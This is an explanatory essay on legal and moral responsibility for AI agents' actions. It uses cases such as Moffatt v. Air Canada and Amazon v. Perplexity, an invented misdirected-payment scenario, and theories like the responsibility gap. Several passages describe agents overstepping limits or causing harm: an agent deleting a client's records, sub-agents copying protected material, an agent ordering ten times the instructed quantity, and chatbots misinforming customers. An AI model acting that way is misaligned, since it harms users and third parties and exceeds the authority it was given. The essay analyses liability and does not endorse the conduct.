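# Responsibility for AI agents' actions in combined systems, under attack and across borders

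## What does it mean to hold someone responsible for an AI agent's act?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as searching a website, deleting a file, sending a message or making a payment. People and businesses give agents work with many steps, often without anyone approving each one. An agent cannot own money or be a defendant in court, so anyone it harms has to find a person, a company or a state to hold responsible. Lawyers, engineers and philosophers often mean different things by "responsible".

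Definitions of an agent vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists the usual parts: a language model that chooses the next step, written instructions, memory, tools that connect the agent to other systems, controls such as human approvals, and a log. The framework also distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how much it decides without a person). For example, an agent that can pay any invoice but must ask before each payment has a wide action-space and little autonomy. Whoever sets an agent's action-space and autonomy determines much of its risk.

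An agent can use another agent as a tool. When one agent, the orchestrator, passes parts of a task to sub-agents, the result is a composed system, whose agents may belong to different companies.

### The parties behind an agent

Most agents involve at least five roles. A model developer trains the model. An agent developer combines the model with instructions, tools and limits. A deployer puts the agent into service, a user gives it a task, and tool providers supply the outside services it calls. One company can fill several of these roles. The principal is whoever the agent acts for, who may not be the person typing. For example, a shop's customer-service agent takes questions from customers but acts for the shop.

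Control over an AI agent is usually split among several parties. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent, but HubSpot's Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's business customers configure them. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of platform and customer, in which neither fully controls or sees what the other contributed.

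In an invented case, a buyer in France uses an AI purchasing agent to order and pay for parts. An Irish firm built the agent on a US company's model and runs it as a service. Before paying a new supplier, the agent has a second agent, run by a Singapore firm, check the supplier's bank details. The second agent reports that the details are correct. The purchasing agent then sends 100,000 euros to an account that does not belong to the supplier, and the bank cannot recover the money. No attacker interfered, and nobody yet knows which step went wrong.

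| Role | What the party does | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model that chooses each step | US company |
| Agent developer | Adds instructions, tools and limits | Irish firm |
| Deployer | Puts the agent into service | Irish firm; the Singapore firm for its own agent |
| User | Gives the agent its task | French buyer, who is also the principal |
| Tool provider | Supplies a service that the agent calls | Singapore firm |

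### Three kinds of attribution, and liability

Suppose the buyer asks who is responsible for the lost money. An engineer might look for the component, step or input that caused the wrong payment (causal attribution). An investigator might look for the person or organisation that ran each agent, or attacked it (identity attribution). A lawyer looks for a rule under which the payment counts as the act of a particular person, company or state (legal attribution). A fourth question is liability, the legal duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate responsibility with liability. That confusion is harmful here because any one of the four questions can be settled while another stays open.

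The staff of a ticket shop might see from their server logs that one automated visitor bought up the stock within a minute. They would then know the cause but might have no idea whose agent it was. Only 7 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check, and 6 looked to websites much like a person using the Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only one whose requests carried a cryptographic signature.

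It can also be clear whose system gave a wrong answer but unclear what caused the error. MyCity, New York City's chatbot for business owners, told them, among other things, that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Farrar (2026) recounts in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that nobody at City Hall had written code for any of these answers. Everyone knew whose chatbot it was, but knowing that a model generated the words did not establish whether the model, its instructions or its source documents were at fault.

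A court can attribute an AI agent's act to a party without holding that party liable. If a company presents its chatbot as speaking for it, a court may well treat a false statement about a refund as the company's own, but a customer who spotted the mistake and lost nothing would have no claim for damages in negligence. A party can also owe compensation without having been careless. English law gives hospitals and employers certain duties that they cannot pass to someone else. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a hospital that owes such a duty to a patient is likely to be liable for harm from an AI system even if its decision to use the system was reasonable.

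### The legal routes to a defendant

Current law does not treat an AI system as a legal person. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) cite Idaho and Utah statutes that rule out personhood for AI, and *Thaler v. Vidal*, a 2022 US appeals court decision that only a natural person can be an inventor. They compare a claim over an AI system to a claim over an animal, where the injured person sues the owner or keeper.

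The main recent account for England and Wales is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 legal statement on unintended harm. It starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality and concludes that existing rules are mostly adequate. The statement does not bind judges, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements.

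Negligence is the general route where no contract settles the matter. In English and US law, a claimant has to establish five things:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. The defendant breached it by failing to take reasonable care.
3. The breach was a factual cause: without it, the harm would not have happened.
4. Harm of that kind was foreseeable.
5. The claimant suffered damage that the law compensates.

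To prove breach in the payment case, the buyer might argue that a careful firm would have confirmed a new supplier's bank details through a second channel. The buyer would then have to show that this check would have caught the error, which may be harder. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), a summary of the taskforce's statement, warns that the reasoning between an AI system's input and output is often opaque and may be unrecoverable afterwards. English courts relax the test for factual causation when several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. The claimant may then only have to show that a party "materially contributed" to the damage. Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce sees no reason in principle to exclude AI cases from this rule. The court would decide separately how to divide the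 loss.

Under strict product liability, a producer is liable for harm caused by a defective product, even if it took care. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that US law recognises defects of design, manufacture and warning, and that an injured person can claim against anyone in the supply chain. According to Enyo Law, English product liability covers only death, personal injury and damage to private property, and applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product such as a robot. A payment that an AI agent sends to the wrong account meets neither condition, so it would not be covered.

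Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrongs, as when an employer answers for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The taskforce holds that this cannot extend to an AI system, because the system is not a legal person whose wrong could pass to the employer. An employer can still be liable for an employee who misuses AI. Gabison and Xian, who work from US law, are more open to the analogy and think vicarious liability may suit agents better as they become more autonomous. They also describe how a principal can be liable without the analogy, through its own carelessness in selecting or supervising an agent. When an agent picks sub-agents, they expect courts to look mainly at supervision.

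Contracts will probably decide most disputes between businesses. Companies use warranties, indemnities and exclusion clauses to agree in advance who bears which loss. The French buyer has a contract with the Irish firm, which has one with the US model developer, but the buyer may have none with the Singapore firm whose agent approved the account. IMDA advises deployers to set out security and performance obligations with outside suppliers in writing, and treats the deploying organisation as accountable for its agents whatever those contracts say. This is guidance, so a court would still need a legal rule to make the deployer pay.

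### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what such systems do. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the common view that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise. He argued that for ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who had that control. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects a candle to explode.

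Machines that learn in use disrupt this division. Matthias imagined an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a business meeting, which causes considerable financial damage. The operator gave no bad command. The lift changes its own settings to suit the building's traffic, so the manufacturer could not have predicted this wait. Nobody had enough control to be justly blamed, and society is unwilling to give up such machines, so a gap in responsibility remains.

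Most of today's agents do not retrain themselves on the job as the lift does, but they are unpredictable for other reasons. Gabison and Xian cite research in which language models behaved differently when given the same prompt repeatedly, or when given irrelevant context. The premise that no one can predict the particular act therefore still holds, but the inference that no one had enough control seems weaker. A deployer who cannot say which payment will go wrong can still know that some will, and can cap the amounts or require approval. Matthias dismissed this kind of statistical knowledge in a footnote because it does not guarantee against errors. But people often hold each other responsible on statistical grounds. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that executives need not have foreseen a subordinate's specific mistake to be responsible for it, if they should have known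 that mistakes of that kind were probable.

Thompson's own subject is an older difficulty, the problem of many hands. In a large organisation, so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. After an oil spill, investigators may find a dozen people who each did something wrong, and the harm will still seem greater than their combined faults can account for. Each person can also say that someone else would have done the same. Thompson rejects that excuse because if it excused one person, it would excuse them all.

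The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits her four barriers to accountability in the context of machine learning: many hands, treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and ownership without liability. At least the first three could arise in the payment case. The US company can say that its model is general-purpose, the Irish firm that it relied on a specialist's check, and the Singapore firm that it only reported what it found, and all of them can blame "the AI".

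The problem of many hands and the responsibility gap call for different remedies. Better records help identify who is responsible when several people each had some control, but not when nobody had any. When control is shared, it also helps to follow Thompson's proposal and name overseers in advance who must watch for structural defects and answer for failing to fix them.

### Blame and liability can come apart

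Matthias deliberately treated moral and legal responsibility together, and the main reply to him starts by separating them. Liability often doesn't require the knowledge and control that blame may require. Producers are liable for defective products even if they made them with care, and employers are liable for wrongs they never ordered. Thompson notes that a state can still fine organisations even if they are not moral agents, and that compensation and deterrence work just as well. The lift's manufacturer could owe the executive damages even if nobody behaved badly.

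*The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* argues that a legal framework does not settle who deserves blame, so people may still want someone to blame after the victim has been fully compensated. This is a real loss for those who care that wrongdoers get what they deserve, but it is a different problem from a victim receiving no compensation.

Still, the reply shows only that a legal system *can* close the gap in liability, and whether one has done so depends on its rules. Under English law, whoever suffers a loss generally bears it if nobody was at fault and no contract says otherwise. If all three companies took reasonable care and the Irish firm validly excluded liability for misdirected payments, the buyer could be left 100,000 euros short. Liability also requires somebody to sue. Farrar describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph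 and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard to treat AI systems somewhat as medieval English law treated animals. Systems with an accountable owner are like dogs, and the owner is responsible for the harm they do. The hard cases are dangerous systems with no owner whom anyone can hold to account, which the proposal compares to wolves.

Mukherjee and Chang think the gap is wider than this. In their hypothetical, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches sub-agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user did not specifically know about the copying and could not supervise it, while the developer can say that its product has many lawful uses, so the usual copyright claims against either would be hard to establish. The taskforce is more confident about harm in general. According to Enyo Law's summary, a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI system's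 autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The two views differ partly because they concern different legal wrongs, since US copyright claims depend on volition, knowledge and supervision in ways that negligence claims do not. The taskforce's test seems more relevant to the misdirected payment, and a firm that sells an agent that can pay strangers would struggle to argue that a payment to the wrong stranger was unforeseeable.

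## Who is responsible when one agent acts for one user?

A case with one agent, one user and no attacker avoids most of the complications of the misdirected payment. Courts have had little trouble deciding who was responsible when a company's own system misinformed a customer, or when two parties' software made a contract. They have found it harder to decide who is acting when a user sends a developer's agent to a website whose operator has forbidden it access.

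### When a company's own system misinforms a customer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued. It linked to another page on the same website, which said that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for a refund of the difference, but Air Canada refused.

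In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled against the airline. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It considered the chatbot just part of the airline's website.

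Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. That meant showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a false statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. It awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages without needing to find out why the chatbot had given the wrong answer.

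The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions. But the reasoning should also apply to an agent that a company uses to deal with its own customers, because the company is the only one besides the software that could be held responsible.

California made a similar idea law in AB 316. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still establish liability, which in a negligence case means proving duty, breach, causation, foreseeability and damage. The defendant can still bring evidence on causation and foreseeability, use any other defence, and argue that someone else was partly at fault.

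If an accounting firm tells an AI agent to tidy its cloud storage and the agent deletes a client's records, AB 316 bars the firm from arguing that the agent did it on its own. The firm can still argue that it had limited the agent's permissions and kept sensible backups, or that no careful firm would have expected the deletion. That last argument relies on much the same facts as the barred one, and courts will have to separate the two. Much will depend on whether the test is the firm's ability to foresee this particular deletion or, as with the misdirected payment, harm of that general kind.

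### Amazon v. Perplexity: whose visit is it?

AB 316 does not help when a defendant blames the user instead of the AI. Perplexity, an AI company, did this when Amazon sued it over Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The Assistant can shop on Amazon.com for a user, including inside the user's password-protected account. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity chose not to send a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon see when the Assistant was active and block it.

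Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, and its Californian counterpart, the CDAFA. To win the CFAA claim, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that depends partly on how likely the claimant is to win. Under her reasoning, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains, an agent's access to an account could be unlawful even if the account's owner had permitted it.

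The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. Its decision depended on how Comet works. The law firm WSGR sets out the process as the court understood it:

1. The user tells the Assistant to find an item on Amazon.com.
2. The browser, which runs on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
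4. Those servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
5. The Assistant carries out the instructions in the browser, which again is the only thing that contacts Amazon.

The judges first found that Perplexity itself did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. They then considered whether Perplexity was using the Assistant as a tool to access those servers, and concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The Supreme Court had held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that "access" means entering a computer system or a part of one. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entering Amazon's computers.

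The Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and the court held that "whoever" means a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it was.

That phrase ruled out only the Assistant, although commentators have given it a lot of weight. It left open whether the user or Perplexity was the one using the tool. Stockopedia reports that Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. He also said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Amazon similarly argued that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they directed the Assistant inside the protected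 parts of the store.

Amazon had a point about control, because someone who types "find me a good kettle" sets the goal, but Perplexity's servers supply the instructions for reaching it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, reads the decision as holding that such instructions were not the kind of control needed for access. The court's better argument was that if Perplexity had broken into Amazon, its customers might have been criminally liable for helping, which the court doubted Congress had wanted. The CFAA imposes criminal as well as civil liability, and under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal statutes against liability.

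The ruling on the Californian claim is harder to defend. The CDAFA defines access more broadly, to include "causing input to" a computer. If Perplexity's instructions lead a browser to send a request to Amazon, Perplexity can naturally be said to have caused the input. The court answered that the question is still who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this was the user.

### The two Facebook precedents, and agents on a developer's servers

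Two earlier cases pointed to different answers. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the CFAA after it caused messages to be sent on Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) distinguishes the case because Power Ventures' own systems caused the messages to go out without first passing through a user's machine. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that the court in *Power Ventures* concentrated on authorisation and largely assumed that access had occurred.

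In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court found that a browser extension had not accessed Meta's servers, because it only collected data that Meta had already sent to its users. Comet's Assistant also clicks and buys, but as with the extension, the company's servers never contacted the website directly.

| Case | What contacted the website's servers | Did the company access them? |
|---|---|---|
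| *Power Ventures* | The company's own systems | Yes, though the court hardly discussed it |
| *BrandTotal* | The user's browser, while an extension collected data | No |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | The user's browser, on instructions from Perplexity's servers | Probably not |
| Agent on the developer's servers | The developer's servers | Undecided |

Many agents do not run on the user's computer. At its launch in 2025, for instance, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent browsed from a virtual computer that OpenAI provided. If a user sent such an agent to Amazon, the developer's servers would be communicating with Amazon's, which would change the answer to the court's first question and make the case much more like *Power Ventures*. Cooley and Ropes & Gray both warn developers that this design carries more risk.

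The developer could still point to the *Cablevision* case, which the law professor Eric Goldman recalls in comments published with McCarthy's article. A company recorded television programmes for its customers, and the court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. The developer could say that its users likewise press the button, wherever the browser runs. The comparison seems weaker for AI agents, because pressing "record" determines exactly what the machine will copy, while asking for a good kettle leaves the agent to choose the pages and perhaps the kettle. Under present law, the developer of a server-run agent is therefore more likely to count as the one who accesses the site, although Amazon would still have to prove the rest of its claim.

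The browser's location would be an odd place to draw the line. A user could type the same request into two products that use the same model and buy the same kettle, and a different party would have "accessed" Amazon in each case, depending on where the browser runs. That location is easy to establish, which is useful in a criminal statute, but it is a poor measure of control. The Ninth Circuit left some room to correct for this. Cooley notes that a developer's greater control over its agent might also support a finding of access, even without a direct connection. Goldman describes the resulting boundary as undefined and currently invisible, and expects inconsistent outcomes and high defence costs.

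### What the ruling left open, and what Amazon did next

"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the court wrote, adding that it had not considered whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. The opinion would not stop a user from suing Perplexity for negligence if the Assistant spent the user's money on the wrong thing. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the court also did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation or whether Amazon had proved enough loss. It ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to succeed on the evidence so far, and the case continues in the district court.

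The court also said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. That can be a powerful remedy. Ropes & Gray describe the case of hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn and won a CFAA ruling in the Ninth Circuit. The district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the dispute ended in a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

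Amazon first tried to overturn the ruling by petitioning the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. It argued that the decision had weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which AI agents may enter their secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court denied the petition on 10 September, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) notes that this left the August ruling in place.

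On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers, and that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Evidence that those servers had contacted Amazon directly would undermine the main fact behind the August decision.

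That same weekend Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Muse users saw a message that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Because the customers made that agreement, the most obvious person to sue for breaking it is the customer who sent the agent. To sue the developer, Amazon needs a contract with the developer or a claim such as tortious interference, which covers a defendant who wrongly induces someone to break a contract. Few shops want to sue their own customers, but Goldman still worries that people could incur serious liability just by failing to check whether each website allows their agent.

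### Who is bound when software makes a contract?

The law on who must pay when an agent places an order is older and clearer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. The Act's official commentary calls an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it, and treats that person as generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

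Suppose a US company tells an AI purchasing agent to order 100 valves, and the agent orders 1,000. The company very probably has a contract for 1,000 valves. UETA lets individuals escape certain errors they make while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as when a shopper mistypes a quantity and gets no chance to correct it. Here the buyer's own agent made the mistake, so the buyer would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which mainly helps if the seller knew of the error or had reason to know. Whether the buyer can recover the cost from the agent's developer depends on their contract and on whether the developer was careless.

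The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the UN's trade law commission UNCITRAL, offers countries a more explicit rule. The contracting parties can agree on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does. Without such an agreement, its actions count as those of the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other side cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A seller who had shipped this buyer 100 valves every month for years might be unable to rely on an order for 1,000 if it shipped them without asking. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it, but its approach seems sensible because it protects honest sellers without rewarding those who notice an error and say nothing.

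Singapore's Court of Appeal faced the same problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems cut the exchange off from outside prices. B2C2's program then sold ether for bitcoin at roughly 250 times the market rate, to customers whose positions the exchange was closing automatically. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

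Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. But nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at the state of mind of B2C2's programmer, mainly when writing the program. The programmer had included an extreme fallback price for times when market data ran short. The majority found that this was not an attempt to exploit a mistake the programmer knew other traders would be making, and B2C2 won on the contract claim. Jonathan Mance dissented. He asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and concluded that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

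The majority's test suits programs like B2C2's, which always respond to the same input in the same way. It would be hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, because nobody chooses its prices in advance. The people who trained the model had no view about valves, and the user may have typed only one sentence. Mance's test and the Model Law's both depend on what a reasonable party would have understood from the transaction itself, so they should work better for AI agents.

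### Is an AI agent a tool, or more like an employee?

UETA and the Ninth Circuit both treat software as a tool. Perplexity has described its product both as a tool and as a worker. In court, ZwillGen reports, it compared the Assistant to ordinary browser functions such as filling in an address. In public, CX Dive reported when the lawsuit began, it accused Amazon of not believing in people's right "to hire labor, to have an assistant or an employee". The second description suggests borrowing from agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another.

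The tool view is attractive because there is always a person behind the act, and no one has to investigate what the software "wanted". It can also protect companies that make tools with many lawful uses. Andrew Ferguson took this position in a September 2024 dissent as a commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC had brought a case against Rytr, a company whose AI writing service could generate customer reviews, for giving its subscribers the means to post fake ones. Ferguson objected that the commission was treating a generative AI tool as illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. He became chairman in January 2025, and the FTC set aside its order against Rytr that December.

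Ferguson's argument is persuasive for a service that drafts text, because a person has to decide to post the fake review. The dissent did not address an agent that decides by itself to write and post one, and the argument is weaker there because there may be no dishonest user to pursue.

The main problem with the tool view is that it does not settle whose tool the agent is. Comet's user and Perplexity's servers both direct the Assistant during the same purchase, so the Ninth Circuit had to choose between them on other grounds. The tool view also causes problems under laws that depend on a state of mind. The law firm Shumaker points out that many statutes impose liability for what a person "knows" or "intends", so courts may have to decide whose knowledge and intent go with an agent's actions. If an agent makes a false statement that neither its user nor its developer intended, calling the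 agent a tool does not establish the intent these statutes require.

Agency law binds a principal to what an agent does within its actual authority, which comes from the principal's instructions, or its apparent authority, which depends on what the principal leads outsiders to believe. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) for applying such rules to software. In the valve case, the buyer's instruction gave the agent actual authority to order 100. The seller could enforce the order for 1,000 only if the buyer had made the agent appear authorized to place orders that large, for instance by registering it with a high spending limit. These rules suit AI agents because people instruct and restrict them much as they would a junior employee.

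The analogy fails when an agent exceeds its authority. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, says that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, and there is a practical reason to agree. If a human agent exceeds their authority and the principal is not bound, the outsider can usually sue the agent for claiming authority they lacked. An AI agent has no money, so if the user were not bound, the outsider would bear the loss despite having no say in which agent the user chose or how the user restricted it. If the outsider is honest, it seems fairer to bind the user and let the user seek compensation from the developer.

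Agency law may be more useful for the relationship between user and developer. A human agent must be loyal to the principal and may not secretly take a commission from a seller. Courts or legislatures could impose a similar duty on the developer of a shopping agent that chooses products for users. The user would then have a claim if the developer had steered purchases towards sellers that paid it, even if the agent had followed the user's instructions exactly.

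## Who is responsible when agents from several companies work together?

The buyer in the payment case picked the Irish firm's purchasing agent but not the Singapore firm's agent, which approved the wrong bank account. The second agent joined after the task had started, perhaps without any person at either company knowing. Most rules on shared responsibility, however, assume that someone put the parts together.

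### How an orchestrator chooses its sub-agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe how four agents could write a financial report. An orchestrator asks one agent to find market news and company filings and another to extract the figures. It passes the news and figures to a third agent, which runs code to analyse trends. The orchestrator then writes up the results. None of the four could produce the report alone. Agents from different companies can cooperate like this through shared protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent, which lets agents find and message each other.

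In the payment case, the process might go like this:

1. The Singapore firm publishes a machine-readable description of its agent, with its skills, its network address and how to log in.
2. The buyer tells the purchasing agent to order parts and pay for them.
3. The model behind the purchasing agent breaks the task into steps. One step is to verify a new supplier's bank details.
4. The agent compares the descriptions available to it and picks the Singapore firm's agent, perhaps because it is the cheapest match.
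5. It sends over the supplier's name and account number. The second agent does the check, possibly with the help of a third that the purchasing agent never sees.
6. The second agent replies that the details are correct. The purchasing agent accepts the reply and pays.

The people involved made only general choices. The Irish firm's engineers let their agent call outside agents, the Singapore firm opened its agent to any caller, and the buyer wanted parts. Nobody decided that these two agents would check this account. On the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan calls such delegation "an emergent runtime decision" and argues that current liability rules assume a human authorised a specific AI system to act.

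How well that description fits depends on where the orchestrator looks for a checking service. If the Irish firm keeps a list of five services, its staff have approved every possible partner, and the orchestrator's choice is like a clerk's choice among approved suppliers. If the orchestrator searches an open directory, the firm has approved only a way of choosing, but that approval is still the firm's decision, as it would be if the firm let a clerk hire anyone who answered an advertisement.

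### Which older doctrines still work?

In US product liability law, the company that assembles a finished product is liable for its defects, including those that come from a part. Under the component-parts rule, the maker of a part is liable if the part was defective, or if the maker played a substantial role in fitting it into the product and this made the product defective. For example, a company that sells a sound, general-purpose switch is not liable for a badly designed heater that another company builds with it.

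Srinivasan points out that the rule assumes fixed parts, so a court would have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer "assembled" a product whose parts it never specified. A court could fairly decide that it did, because the developer built a product designed to assemble others. The rule is harder to apply when the harm comes from agents interpreting the same message differently. Suppose the Singapore firm's agent returned "account valid", meaning that the account existed, and the purchasing agent treated this as confirmation that the account belonged to the supplier. Each agent may have worked as its maker intended, so the buyer might be unable to show that the checking agent was defective. The Singapore firm also had no role in designing the combination.

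The rule also applies to fewer cases than this discussion suggests. Mukherjee and Chang cite the influential *Restatement* on US product liability, which covers "tangible personal property", and US product liability generally excludes purely financial losses. The rule is therefore more useful when a delivery robot injures someone than when an agent misdirects a payment.

Vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for their employees' acts, would help the buyer even less. Srinivasan argues that it requires a principal who authorised the specific action, and that the chain of authority breaks when agents delegate across companies. That seems too strict, since employers can be liable even for acts they expressly forbade if the acts fell within the job. Apart from an AI system's lack of legal personality, the greater obstacle is that the Singapore firm looks like an independent contractor.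 Gabison and Xian note that hiring a contractor does not make the hiring party vicariously liable, and that courts look at the contract and at how much control the hiring party exercised. The Irish firm pays for a check and has no say in how the Singapore firm performs it.

US agency law has a more promising rule. An agent may appoint a sub-agent only with the principal's express or implied permission, and is then responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct. Companies can be agents in this legal sense, though software cannot. If the Irish firm acts as the buyer's agent and brings in the Singapore firm, it is responsible to the buyer for the Singapore firm's mistakes. It would not matter much that software made the appointment, because the law already lets people bind themselves through software. It is an open question whether the Irish firm is acting for the buyer or merely selling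 a product.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known US case on a similar question. Derek Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability, although Workday was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. According to the complaint, employers had handed its software their traditional function of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. Lin distinguished this from software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria. In May 2025 she let the age claims go forward provisionally as a collective action.

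Both rulings came before any finding that the software had discriminated. They also interpret employment statutes that cover an employer's "agent", so they do not make every software vendor an agent in contract or negligence law. But Lin's test, which is based on the function the customer handed over, would be useful elsewhere. The Irish firm's product chooses suppliers, checks them and pays them, which is most of what a purchasing department does. A court that followed her reasoning could more easily find that the firm acted for the buyer, and the rule on sub-agents would then give the buyer a claim.

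The remaining possibility is joint wrongdoing. When several parties' carelessness produces a single loss, courts can often hold each of them liable. Srinivasan sees evidence as the main difficulty, because without a record of what passed between the agents, a claimant cannot show what each company contributed. Courts sometimes relieve the claimant of this burden. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the claimant's direction and a pellet hit his eye, but he could not prove whose gun it came from. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. However, both hunters had clearly been careless. The French buyer cannot yet show that either firm was careless, and if the agents misunderstood each other, perhaps neither firm was.

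### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has dealt with part of this problem by dropping the need to prove carelessness. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (changed from 9 December by a correction in May 2026). It expressly counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that one of the directive's recitals treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

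The Directive's definition of a component suits composed systems well, because a component can be intangible and need only be "inter-connected with" the main product. The main product's manufacturer is liable for a defective component if the connection was within its control, which includes connections by others that it authorised or consented to. The component's manufacturer is also liable, unless it proves that the defect came from the main product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer.

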